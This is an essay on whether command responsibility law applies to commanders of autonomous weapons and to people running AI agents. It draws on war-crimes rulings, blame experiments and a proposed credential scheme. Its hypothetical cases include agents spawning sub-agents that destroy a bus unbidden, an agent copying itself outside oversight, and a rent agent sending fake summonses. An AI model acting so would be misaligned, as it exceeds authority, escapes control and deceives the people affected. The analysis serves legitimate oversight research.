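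Armies could find out how well testing predicts mistaken attacks by comparing their records of these attacks with the test reports written before each one. They would count the attacks that matched a known fault and check whether the error rate in the field was close to the rate in testing. They should do this separately for software that had recently changed. The people who classify the failures should not know who might be prosecuted, because almost any accident looks predictable afterwards. Governments may not want to publish these records, but an independent inspector with access to them could report the totals.

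An experiment could test how much opacity matters. Researchers could show one group of officers a system's track record and another group the same record plus the best available explanation of its behaviour. Both groups would then predict which new engagements the system would get wrong. If the second group did much better, a commander without an explanation would be at a disadvantage. If the groups did equally well, the lack of an explanation would be a poor excuse for a commander who had the track record.

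Even if everyone agreed that a drone attacks the wrong truck once in 200 engagements, it would still be a legal question whether that rate was alarming enough to require inquiry. Courts would have to decide this case by case, unless lawmakers set thresholds for different weapons and places. With a threshold, the brigadier would at least know in advance what he was expected to find out.

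## Whether a superior can control and correct a machine

A commander who knows about a danger is liable only if he could have done something about it. The brigadier may know that his drones attack a civilian truck once in 200 engagements, but he is not liable for the next mistake if he has no practical power over them. Yamashita's lawyers relied on this limit when they described his lost communications. Commanders have several kinds of power over machines, some usable only before launch and others only after someone has died.

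### What counts as effective control

The basic test of a superior's control comes from the Čelebići appeal of 2001. One of the accused, Zejnil Delalić, had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area around the Čelebići camp. The news organisation IWPR reported that the trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution argued on appeal that an ability to exercise influence should be enough. In a passage reproduced in IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, the appeals judges instead required "material abilities to prevent subordinate offences or to punish subordinate offenders", and found too little support in state practice for a rule based on substantial influence.

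A brigadier lacks the material ability to stop a drone if his signal never reaches it, even if his manual gives him the right to stop it. Buchan and Tsagourias add that control in a single instance is not enough, so a technician who happens to be able to abort one flight does not become the drone's commander.

The Čelebići judges did not define how a superior must exercise control, so the means could be technical. But their test, which requires the ability to prevent or punish crimes, is easier to meet for soldiers than for machines. A Case Matrix Network digest includes an appeal ruling in the case of Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, that the ability to prevent a crime is not always necessary to prove effective control. A general who could not have stopped a distant unit may still be its superior because he could court-martial its members afterwards. A commander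 cannot punish a drone, so the prosecution would normally have to show that he could have prevented the attack.

### From choosing the mission to retraining

The brigadier's most reliable way to control the drone is to choose its mission, because this requires neither a radio link nor an understanding of the software. But Spadaro's mortar example shows that this power alone does little to make the drone a subordinate.

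He can also limit where and for how long the drones operate. These limits lead to fewer engagements and so fewer mistaken attacks, although each engagement is as risky as before. They still work when the link fails, provided the drone can determine its position. If the enemy jams its satellite navigation, it may cross the boundary without detecting it.

A superior learns from testing which limits to set on a drone, though testing gives him no direct power over it. Buchan and Tsagourias would require him to make sure that someone has tested the weapon and protected it from tampering, but not to check every line of code. His own power is to demand the test results and refuse to launch without them.

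Live supervision depends on how much each person has to watch. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each selects a target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 20 seconds per target, and less when several drones select targets at once. A brigadier in command can't review the strikes himself, but he can give operators more time per target by assigning more of them or launching fewer drones.

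A recall order works only if it arrives before the strike. If a drone strikes eight seconds after selecting a target, and the operator needs twelve seconds to notice a mistake and press the recall button, the operator is too late to stop that attack and can only prevent the next one.

Withdrawing the drones from service is slower, but it prevents every later attack. The brigadier can ground those in his brigade, but only a more senior officer can ground the army's whole fleet. Retraining may remove the cause of the fault, but usually somebody else has to do it. If the manufacturer is free to ignore the brigadier's request, the brigadier has only influence over the retraining, though he still controls whether the faulty drones fly in the meantime. He may also control which updates reach them. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a commander who allows automatic updates must exclude any that could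 compromise the weapon's ability to comply with the law.

A commander may therefore lack several of these powers and still have effective control through another power. In the appeal of the Rwandan colonel Théoneste Bagosora, which Case Matrix Network also excerpts, the judges held that which measures are necessary and reasonable is a matter of evidence and depends on the superior's degree of control. They added that a crisis does not relieve a superior of his duty.

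### The acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba

The ICC's main decision on what a distant commander must do concerns Bemba's operation in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, the trial judges unanimously convicted him on 21 March 2016 of murder and rape, as both war crimes and crimes against humanity, and of pillaging. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

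In Bemba's appeal, the majority of the International Criminal Court's appeal judges (2018) held that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority also found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

Bemba set up an inquiry early in the operation, and a court martial convicted soldiers of pillaging. He later sent two more fact-finding missions and wrote to the UN representative in the country. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate. The inquiry had not questioned suspects about murder or pursued reports of rape, and the army had tried only seven soldiers, over minor items and small sums of money. The judges listed other things Bemba could have done, such as training and supervising his troops properly, removing officers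 who condoned crimes and keeping the troops away from civilians. He could also have withdrawn the troops, which he first considered in November 2002 but did only in March 2003.

The majority objected to this way of judging him. A commander need not take every conceivable measure, and he may choose the one that disrupts his operations least if he can reasonably expect it to work. Judges who compare the crimes with a list of hypothetical measures risk judging with hindsight. They must identify what a reasonably diligent commander would have done.

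The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators partly depended on the local authorities. In its view, the judges had overlooked evidence that he asked the country's prime minister for an international inquiry, and had made too much of his wish to protect his movement's reputation. It also held that they should not have relied on his failure to redeploy the troops, because the prosecution had not given him proper notice of that allegation.

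One contributor to ICC Forum argues that the majority set a low standard for a rule that demands "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that a commander's motives can help show whether a measure was reasonable, and that the majority did not adequately address the issues raised by the point about remote commanders. The criticism about remote commanders seems right. Two of Bemba's missions had worked inside the Central African Republic, so distance made investigation harder but not impossible.

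This judgment is weaker support than it seems for a commander whose drones were out of contact. The majority did not decide that Bemba lacked effective control, and his troops had officers he could reach. The commander cannot reach a drone beyond radio range, but he usually knows this before he launches it, so the measures available to him include what he could have done beforehand. If he left off a setting that would have made the drone return when it lost its link, the prosecution can name the kind of specific measure the majority wanted. If the enemy cut the link unexpectedly and no such setting existed, he has a much better defence.

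The majority's allowance for military drawbacks also helps him. He need not ground every drone if he can reasonably expect a milder measure to work, such as keeping them away from water tankers, but he can't reasonably expect that if nobody knows what causes the errors. Buchan and Tsagourias give the extreme example of a cyber weapon that malfunctions inside a closed enemy network and cannot receive commands. They think the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. Few commanders would want to do that, but they may have no less disruptive option.

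Miller would have the commander decide before launch what the weapon does if it loses contact. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal version called an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Commanders would rehearse in simulations, with fast events slowed down and slow ones sped up so that people could follow them. They would then authorise what the system may do on its own.

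Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, concedes that the medical documents have a poor record, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and it is hard to plan for every possibility. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for because their makers can restrict what they do. A directive would be good evidence that a commander had considered the loss of contact, but it would not prove that he had kept effective control, since he might have authorised far too much.

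### A machine cannot be punished

Commanders of soldiers also have a duty to punish crimes after they happen. The Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which the trial judges in Bemba defined to include restraining and holding back. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can restrain a machine in this way. They say the commander should withdraw the weapon until it is safe, and have the defect repaired or refer it to programmers or the military's cyber command. The commander should also investigate and report what happened. Scharf and Bazzy would add discipline for the humans involved.

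Correction may prevent more deaths than punishment. A prison sentence stops one soldier from killing again and perhaps deters a few others, whereas a repair can remove the fault from every copy of the software. Punishment also affects how other soldiers behave because, as the Kubura judges recognised, troops take impunity as acceptance. Similarly, if the faulty drones are flying again the next morning, their operators may reasonably conclude that hitting civilian trucks is acceptable.

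Correcting a machine is a poor substitute for condemning a wrongdoer. When a soldier murders a driver, the family can see a court declare that the soldier did wrong, but when a drone kills a driver, the family may learn only that the army has updated the software. Discipline fills this gap only if one of the humans involved deserves it, and an officer who punishes an innocent operator because he cannot punish the drone commits a second injustice.

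The investigation should therefore cover people as well as software. Article 28 refers to authorities that can investigate and prosecute, so an engineering report to the manufacturer would not satisfy it. The engineers might find nothing wrong with the drone if an operator had deliberately told it to attack civilian trucks. The commander should also have someone preserve the original software and its records before the repair, or investigators may be unable to reconstruct the attack.

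The Bemba majority held that a commander is not at fault merely because an inquiry he set up fell short. The court must also establish that the shortcomings were serious, that he knew of them, that they could have been corrected, and that he had the authority to correct them. A brigadier who sends a faulty drone to the testing centre is therefore not liable just because the engineers miss the cause. He may be liable if they tell him they never received the flight records and he does not send them.

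The power to correct a weapon probably would not satisfy the "punish" half of the Čelebići test. Suppose the brigadier could not have stopped the first attack but could ground the drones afterwards. He would have control over a second attack, but grounding the drones would not be punishment for the first. It is easier to argue that correction counts at the ICC, where Article 28 uses the broader word "repress", but the article still requires the crime to result from his failure to exercise control.

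### Inheriting a faulty system

Suppose the brigadier's drones attacked a civilian truck in May, he left in June, and his successor found the report in July. Under the 2003 decision on Kubura in the Hadžihasanović case, the successor would not be liable for failing to punish the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that one of the Nuremberg tribunals and the ICC's pre-trial judges in Bemba also required the superior to have control at the time of the crimes. The causal wording of Article 28 makes it harder still to hold the successor liable.

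If he keeps using the drones, however, he has information about the fault, he can ground them, and any further attack happens under his command. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat this as a breach of his duty to prevent new crimes, which does not conflict with the 2003 decision. The decision matters mainly if he retires the drones and hides the report. No further attack then occurs, and command responsibility does not cover his failure, however disgraceful, to have the first one investigated.

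A former superior may be harder to hold responsible when a weapon has a delayed effect. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss a logic bomb, which is hidden code that activates when certain conditions occur. An officer who plants one in March and leaves before it shuts down a hospital in September may no longer have control when the harm occurs. His successor has control only if he can deactivate the bomb, and he may not know it exists.

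Proper handover records would help with both problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each military function that uses AI, and written records whenever accountability passes to another officer. If the record lists every active system, its software version and its known faults, the successor can hardly claim he had no reason to know. Under the "should have known" test, a successor who receives no such list should ask for one.

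### Agents that create other agents

A commander may not even know which machines are under his command. Suppose he tells a controlling system to stop supplies from reaching the enemy's front line. The system creates one AI agent to search drone footage and another to plan attacks. The second agent creates a third, and on a task no human assigned, the third sends a drone to a bridge, where it destroys a bus.

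That alone should not excuse him. A general rarely gives orders to a private, and the Čelebići judges accepted that subordination can be indirect. But the general's officers pass on his orders and can tell him when something goes wrong. The question is whether the chain of agents does this as well.

Blycha and colleagues propose a design meant to keep a military system within the limits its responsible officer has authorised. A registry would link each system to the armed forces, and machine-readable rules would record who the responsible officer was and what he had authorised. Software or hardware attached to the system would check each act against those rules beforehand, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human. For certain attacks, the rules could require two officers to approve.

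Agents could create other agents only within the commander's limits on their number and on how many generations there could be. Each new agent would receive a digital credential that gave it no more authority than its creator had. Cancelling the first agent's credential would also cancel the credentials of all agents descended from it, even if the controlling system did not cooperate. A system out of contact would have authority only within the limits on time, area and target type that it had carried since launch.

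This would make it much easier to trace the attack on the bus to the commander. The records would show which agent sent the drone and whose authority it was using, even after the agent no longer existed. However, tracing an act to a commander does not prove he could have prevented it. The ability to cancel every credential at once is better evidence of control, provided the cancellation arrives in time.

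The proposal has other limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The checks cannot block a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, and agents that each stay within their permissions might still destroy the bus through their combined actions. A human who is referred difficult cases may not consider them carefully. An agent that copies itself onto hardware outside the scheme loses its credentials, so systems that check credentials will not deal with it, but it can keep running. The paper plans simulations to test the design and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

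The commander's own choices about these agents would matter in court. If he let the controlling system create them without limit, he could hardly argue that there were too many to supervise. If he allowed only two generations and a software fault produced a third, he would have a stronger claim that the third was outside his control.

### Evidence of control

Buchan and Tsagourias list four signs that, according to the trial judges in Bemba, might show that a commander lacked effective control: another authority with exclusive power over the forces, disobedience, a weak or malfunctioning chain of command, and intermediaries who stop the commander from exercising control. The table shows similar reasoning applied to machines.

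| What a court could examine | Evidence of effective control | Evidence of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop orders in exercises | They nearly always worked in time to prevent a strike | They often arrived late or failed |
| Authority over settings | The commander's staff could change the area, duration and targets | Only an ally or contractor could change them |
| Behaviour without a link | The weapon stopped at limits the commander had set | It continued under settings he could not change |
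| Supervisors' workload | They had time to examine each target and intervene | Targets appeared faster than anyone could review them |
| Sub-agents | One order stopped all of them | Some continued after the controlling system stopped |
| Withdrawal from service | The commander could ground the weapon himself | He could only ask someone else to do so |

The evidence of control will often be mixed. For example, a commander may be unable to interrupt any individual strike but free to ground the weapon at any time. He then has effective control over whether the attacks continue, and his liability depends on when he had enough information to be obliged to ground the weapon.

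A court should be careful with evidence from the right-hand column if the commander created the problem himself. Otherwise, a commander could protect himself by disabling the stop button before launch. The court should judge him by what he could have done when he still had control.

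## Whether blaming the superior is fair and whether it works

A court might find that a commander should have known about a fault in his drones and could have grounded them. Convicting him of a war crime could still be unfair, and it might not protect anyone.

### Blaming a superior for his own neglect

The moral case for command responsibility starts from the superior's role. An officer who accepts a command gains power over armed people who can do terrible harm, and civilians depend on him to use that power. If he makes no effort to find out what his troops are doing, he is already at fault before any of them commits a crime. If they do commit crimes, we can blame them for those crimes and the officer for his neglect.

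Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, makes this argument in detail. He argues that serious neglect deserves punishment in its own right, not that the need to prevent atrocities outweighs fairness to the accused. The activity must carry an obvious risk to others, and the person must fall far short of the care it requires. A railway switch operator who plays cards and forgets about an approaching train would meet this standard, because his forgetting shows how little he cared about the passengers, but a commander who is slow to read a report in the middle of a battle would not.

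Robinson also argues that ignorance can be worse than knowledge. A commander who tells his staff never to report crimes by his troops shows more contempt for civilians than one who monitors his troops, learns of a risk and hopes that nothing will happen. Yet the Yugoslavia tribunal's notice test benefits the first commander.

Much of this applies to the colonel who released a program after ignoring a technician's warning. He accepted power over something dangerous and took too little care with it. But the argument is weaker for some other commanders. Robinson bases the duty of vigilance on the long history of soldiers killing and raping civilians, and a new weapon has no such history. If tests suggest that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the risk may not be obvious. A battalion commander may also have had no say in whether his unit received the weapon, in which case the general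 who chose it accepted more of the risk than he did by taking command.

### Damaška's objection

In a 2001 article on the "shadow side" of command responsibility, the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that the doctrine turns a careless omission into an intentional crime. A superior who may not even have condoned the crimes is "stigmatized in the same way as the intentional perpetrators". Damaška thought it wrong to associate an official with murderers and torturers merely because he negligently failed to realise what his subordinates were about to do. The problem is worst with genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group, because a court may convict a careless commander who had no such intent.

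Robinson replies that the commander is an accessory, and accessories need not share the perpetrator's intent. The Rwanda tribunal accepted, for example, that a person can be an accomplice to genocide without personally intending to destroy the group. Nor is a person who helps a murderer normally called a murderer.

This answers part of the objection. But an ordinary accomplice usually knows what he is helping with, and a careless commander may not. Robinson concedes that negligence would normally seem too little for this kind of liability, but argues that the special dangers of command justify an exception. The public may also miss the distinction between an accessory and a perpetrator if the verdict it hears is "guilty of genocide". International law has no fixed sentence reduction for accessories, so judges have to reflect the difference case by case.

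A separate, lesser offence of negligent command, as in German and Croatian law, would remove most of the problem. Robinson thinks such an offence understates what the commander did, because the commander's neglect contributed to the crimes. That is a fair objection when soldiers commit the crimes.

Whether Damaška's objection is stronger for machines depends on what the court convicts the superior of. If it convicts the colonel of attacking a hospital, the objection is much stronger, because nobody intended to attack one. The label would describe a crime that did not take place, which is worse than exaggerating a careless officer's part in a real massacre. Robinson's reply would not work here, because an accessory needs a perpetrator to assist. Nor would a guiltier person be on trial to remind the public that the colonel was only careless.

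If the law instead creates an offence of negligently supervising a weapon, Damaška's objection largely disappears. The offence's name describes what the colonel did, and he cannot be confused with an intentional killer because nobody killed intentionally. The judge would still have to decide how much the number of deaths should affect the sentence, since two officers may ignore the same warning and only one of their programs may strike a hospital.

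### What experiments show about commanders

Oimann and Salatino compare the doctrine with psychological research on how commanders feel and whom other people blame. They find that applying it to machines is sound in theory but troubling in practice.

Some of their evidence suggests that people find it natural to treat a machine as a subordinate. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their PackBots (small military robots), gave them battlefield promotions, and mourned the ones they lost. Like sailors naming their ships, this shows affection more than a belief that the robots are responsible for their actions.

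The main worry comes from research on the "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's own actions. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they know what they ought to say, so psychologists often ask them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the result.

In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), 36 women in groups of three took turns as a commander, an agent who pressed the key, and a "victim" who could receive a painful electric shock. Each shock earned the person who chose it five euro cents. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the participants estimated the delay. Shorter estimates are taken as a sign of a stronger sense of having caused the outcome. Agents who chose freely estimated 437 milliseconds on average. Commanders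 estimated 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched an agent choose. On this measure, giving the order felt no more like causing the shock than watching did.

The same commanders rated their own responsibility at 81.5% on average, not significantly below the 89% they reported as free agents. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the commanders knew they should feel responsible and answered accordingly. The women in this experiment spoke their orders and pressed no key, so the longer estimates may partly reflect the lack of a physical action. Commanding did not consistently make people harsher, as participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents in this experiment but fewer in a second one with 33 women.

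For evidence about machines, Oimann and Salatino rely on an early version of *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022). Participants in its two studies ordered a human or a robot to give shocks, or passed on an experimenter's order to a human. The table shows how responsible they said they felt.

| Role | First study (40 recruited) | Second study (48 recruited) |
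|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 82% | 86.2% |
| Commanding a human | 81% | 75.6% |
| Passing on an order | 56.2% | 55.8% |

Oimann and Salatino report that people felt more responsible when commanding a robot, but only the second study clearly supports this. Its time estimates, usable for 28 people, showed no difference between the three roles. The "robot" was a mechanical device that pressed whichever button the participant chose, so the results are more relevant to an officer firing a missile than to one supervising a weapon that selects its own targets.

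In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a human or an AI system, and participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general who sent the aircraft were. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI system. Oimann and Salatino, citing an earlier version of the paper, say that Japanese participants blamed the general equally in both cases, but the published article reports a difference in Japan too.

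Participants still blamed the general who sent the AI system less than they blamed a human pilot. They put a surprising amount of blame on the AI system itself, although less than on the pilot. Oimann and Salatino think this reflects a real limit on how much responsibility can pass from a machine to its commander, who can be responsible for deploying it but not fully for what it then does.

They also mention a reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who see no reason why the total blame should match what a human pilot would have deserved. The reply seems right. If the colonel was careless, he deserves blame for carelessness, regardless of how much a murderer would have deserved in his place. The wish to punish somebody is also a poor guide to whether anyone deserves punishment. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that this wish cannot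 justify punishment when a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

Oimann and Salatino accept that a commander can be responsible without feeling responsible, and they do not reject the doctrine of command responsibility. If giving orders makes harm feel more distant, that is a reason to impose a duty to supervise. Their practical concern is that commanders might overuse machines to shift blame onto them. The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* supports this concern. According to Kneer and Christen, superiors in the experiment avoided more punishment by delegating to machines than by delegating to people.

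It is unclear how well any of this applies to serving officers. A more recent brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even to spare someone. Military training may therefore change the feelings these experiments measure.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which people blame the nearest human for what an automated system did, although that person had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

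One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those. Elish argues that automation helped create the situation in which they made them.

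The human in a crumple zone may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who police said had been streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She should have been watching the road, but Uber had relied on one bored person to catch the car's mistakes.

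An analyst who has twenty seconds to approve each target is in a similar position, especially if automation bias makes him less likely to object. Investigators can easily find him because his name is on the approval, but *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* cautions that tracing a decision to a person is not the same as holding that person accountable.

Supporters of command responsibility can reply that it moves blame up the hierarchy. The analyst is nobody's superior, so the doctrine does not apply to him. The liability of the officer above him depends on whether that officer knew the checks were failing and could have fixed them. A superior without effective control has a defence, which should keep the doctrine from creating new crumple zones.

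This is a good answer in principle, but the blame may not rise very far in practice. Evidence that a commander knew tends to be strongest near the events, and a general can more plausibly say that nobody told him. The official who bought the system and the company that built it are usually outside the chain of command. The person most exposed to blame could be an officer in the middle, like the Australian commander The Cove describes, who has to answer for recommendations from a model he did not build. His authority makes him look responsible, but he may not be able to demand a better model or more time.

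The experiments do not settle whether people would blame an operator before the general, because Kneer and Christen's story has no operator between the general and the AI pilot. A better test would add a junior officer with only a few seconds to press a stop button.

### The collision of the USS Fitzgerald

The US Navy's strict custom of holding captains accountable shows how far up blame can go. Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for his ship "absolute", and the navy often removes captains after accidents without having to prove that they committed a crime.

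Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. His standing orders required Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, who was in charge on the bridge, to call him when other ships came close, but she had not done so.

In August the navy removed Benson, along with his second-in-command and the ship's most senior enlisted sailor. Days later another destroyer from the same fleet, the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. The navy then removed the admiral in charge of the fleet and two other senior officers.

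The criminal cases achieved much less. In January 2018 the navy announced charges, including negligent homicide, against Benson and three junior officers from the *Fitzgerald*. Coppock pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the court reprimanded her and took half her pay for three months. The navy dropped the homicide charge against Benson that June. In April 2019 it abandoned the remaining charges against him and Lieutenant Natalie Combs, and the secretary of the navy publicly censured them instead. The fourth officer never went to trial.

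The navy's insistence on accountability had damaged the prosecution. Senior admirals had spoken publicly about the officers' failures, and Benson's lawyers argued that this made a fair trial impossible. In December 2018 a military judge disqualified the admiral overseeing the case.

No subordinate had committed a war crime, and the charges concerned each officer's own conduct, so this was not command responsibility in the international sense. The case still helps test the claim that blame moves up. The navy dismissed officers as senior as the commander of the fleet, but the criminal charges over the *Fitzgerald* were brought only against people who had been on board. In 2020 the US National Transportation Safety Board mainly faulted the ship's crew, but it also criticised the navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue, not all of which a captain could have fixed.

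An army could treat the brigadier the same way if his drones attacked a water tanker. It could relieve him because it had lost confidence in him, and prosecute him only if he had been seriously careless. Dismissal can end a career, but it is easier to justify on weaker evidence because it does not label him a war criminal. That also makes it easier to abuse, since an army can quickly replace a brigadier without fixing the software.

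### How often courts convict, and what sentences they give

Few superiors have gone to prison solely for failing to prevent or punish crimes. Yamashita was hanged, although Murphy and others questioned what the commission had convicted him of. The table lists some later cases in which the final conviction rested entirely on such a failure.

| Superior | Tribunal and year | Subordinates' crimes | Final sentence |
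|---|---|---|---|
| Iwane Matsui, Japanese general | Tokyo, 1948 | Massacres and rapes at Nanjing | Death |
| Pavle Strugar | Yugoslavia, 2008 | Shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town | 7½ years |
| Enver Hadžihasanović, Bosnian general | Yugoslavia, 2008 | Murder and cruel treatment | 3½ years |
| Rasim Delić, Bosnian army commander | Yugoslavia, 2008 | Cruel treatment of prisoners | 3 years |
| Amir Kubura | Yugoslavia, 2008 | Plunder | 2 years |
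| Anatole Nsengiyumva, Rwandan officer | Rwanda, 2011 | Genocide and other crimes | 15 years |
| Théoneste Bagosora | Rwanda, 2011 | Genocide and other crimes | 35 years |

The Yugoslavia tribunal's sentences suggest that its judges did not treat these commanders like murderers, which partly answers Damaška. The Rwandan cases are closer to what he feared, at least in the name of the crime, because both men were found guilty of genocide as superiors. Those cases also involved killing on a far larger scale.

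The small number of cases makes the doctrine look less important than it was. When prosecutors proved both that a superior had ordered a crime and that he had failed to prevent it, the tribunals normally convicted him of ordering it and counted his rank against him at sentencing, so these cases do not appear in a list like this one.

Still, the record would not frighten a commander today very much. The first person the ICC convicted as a commander, Bemba, won his appeal. After the report on alleged killings in Afghanistan, the Australian government's main sanction against senior officers was to withdraw some of their medals in 2024. Governments seem more willing to take away honours and jobs than to seek prison sentences, as in the US Navy.

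### Does the threat of punishment change behaviour?

Robinson argues that carelessness can be deterred, contrary to a common argument. He borrows the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a man who drives while gazing into his girlfriend's eyes. Punishment could remind him to watch the road next time. A commander can similarly decide to set up a reporting system or read a test report. The example shows that deterrence is possible but isn't evidence that it happens.

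Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Command responsibility should therefore be a weak deterrent, because convictions are rare. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that the ICC appears to deter some governments, and rebel groups that want legitimacy, from killing civilians. But they studied the court as a whole, so their results don't show whether Article 28 made commanders supervise their troops more carefully.

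The shock experiments give some indirect evidence. In Caspar and colleagues' second study, people who felt more responsible tended to order fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39), so making commanders feel responsible might make them more careful. However, the same participants felt about ten percentage points more responsible when commanding the robot than when commanding the human, yet ordered almost the same number of shocks (22.6 out of 60 for the robot and 22.5 for the human). The correlation may instead arise because considerate people both feel more responsible and order fewer shocks.

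The US Navy's record is not encouraging either. Its custom of dismissing commanders after accidents was old and well known, yet its ships in the western Pacific had four serious accidents in 2017. Nobody knows how many others the custom prevented, but fear of dismissal could not give exhausted crews more sleep or better training.

A badly designed rule could also make commanders behave worse. Under the notice test, for example, a commander of drones might avoid asking for test results. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises the philosopher John Danaher's warning that a rule that is too strict could hold back useful robots. Suppose the brigadier's human pilots attack the wrong truck four times as often as his drones do. If he risks prison for the drones' mistakes but not for the pilots' honest ones, he has a reason to send the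 pilots. Over 400 engagements, he should then expect eight mistaken attacks instead of two.

Deterrence might work better for a narrow duty, such as grounding a weapon within a day of learning about a dangerous fault. A commander would know what the duty required and could expect to be caught for ignoring it, because the weapon's records would show whether it had been grounded. An army could test this by introducing the duty in some units before others and comparing how quickly each group grounded faulty weapons.

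## Civilian superiors and the people who run AI agents

Most people who run AI agents are civilians who use them at work, for example at a software company, bank or shop, or at home to book travel. Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute is the part of the doctrine closest to their position. It covers civilian superiors and is more lenient than the military rule.

### The civilian rule

Article 28(b) applies to superiors who are not military commanders and do not act as such, who could include a minister, a mayor or a company director. Such a person is liable for his subordinates' crimes only if he knew of them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Unlike a military commander, he cannot be liable merely because he failed to find out.

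The information also has to be stronger than the Yugoslavia tribunal's notice test requires. A superior who receives two reports that a unit shot villagers in March should ask questions, but the reports may not "clearly indicate" that the unit will shoot more villagers in April.

The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control". The director of a haulage company could be liable if its drivers take prisoners to an execution site in company trucks during working hours, but would not be liable for crimes that one of them commits with a militia on a day off.

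The American delegation proposed the civilian test partly because military commanders control lethal force. It also pointed out that an army can punish disobedience as a crime, while a civilian employer can usually do little more than dismiss people. A commander is also responsible for his soldiers at all hours, but a civilian supervises his staff only at work.

These reasons are weaker for AI agents. Most agents are not lethal, which is a good argument for lighter penalties. But a company usually has more control over an agent than over an employee. The agent has no activities outside work, and the company can record everything it does and switch it off without a disciplinary hearing.

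### The director of the tea factory

Alfred Musema ran the Gisovu tea factory in western Rwanda. In 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted him of genocide, extermination and rape and sentenced him to life in prison. The judges found that he had taken part in attacks on Tutsi refugees in the hills of Bisesero, alongside factory workers who arrived in factory vehicles. They held him responsible both for his own acts and as the workers' superior. The appeals judges overturned the rape conviction in 2001 but left the sentence unchanged.

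Musema had no military rank. The judges found that he was a superior mainly because he could appoint and dismiss the factory's employees. He could have removed workers who took part in the killing, or threatened to. He could also have tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms.

The judges did not hold him responsible as a superior for what other local people did, including villagers who grew tea for the factory. These people considered him powerful, but the prosecution had not proved that he controlled them. The judges in the Čelebići appeal also treated influence without control as insufficient.

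The case is little help on what a civilian superior must know, because Musema was at the attacks and the Rwanda tribunal had no separate test of knowledge for civilians. The case is more useful on control. Someone who does not understand why an AI agent misbehaves can still take away its passwords, email account and payment card, much as Musema could have taken away the trucks.

### Developers, companies and users

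Suppose a property company has an AI agent collect overdue rent. The agent finds that tenants pay faster when a letter looks official, and starts sending them fake court summonses. A separate firm developed the agent's model. A woman who rents out one apartment uses the same model through a personal subscription, and her agent also sends fake summonses. The table shows what a duty modelled on command responsibility might require of the company, the developer and the woman.

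| | Developer | Property company | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tests or customers' reports show that the model impersonates officials | A tenant complains and encloses the summons | A tenant asks about a summons she never sent |
| Inquiry | Look for the same behaviour in other tests and, where privacy rules allow, in other customers' use | Read the agent's other letters | Read what the agent has sent in her name |
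| Correction | Block the behaviour and retrain the model | Stop the agent and cancel its access to email | Stop the agent |
| Reporting | Warn customers | Tell every tenant who received a summons, and the court | Tell the tenant that the summons is false |

The civilian test is about right for the individual user. She can't be expected to audit a product that millions of people use, but once a tenant shows her a fake summons, she has no excuse for letting the agent continue.

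The same test is too lenient for the property company. It has a copy of every letter, but if nobody reads the letters or the complaints, nobody consciously disregards what they show. Amnesty International's objection to rewarding commanders who never set up a reporting system is stronger here, because the company could find out what its agent was doing without sending anyone into a war zone.

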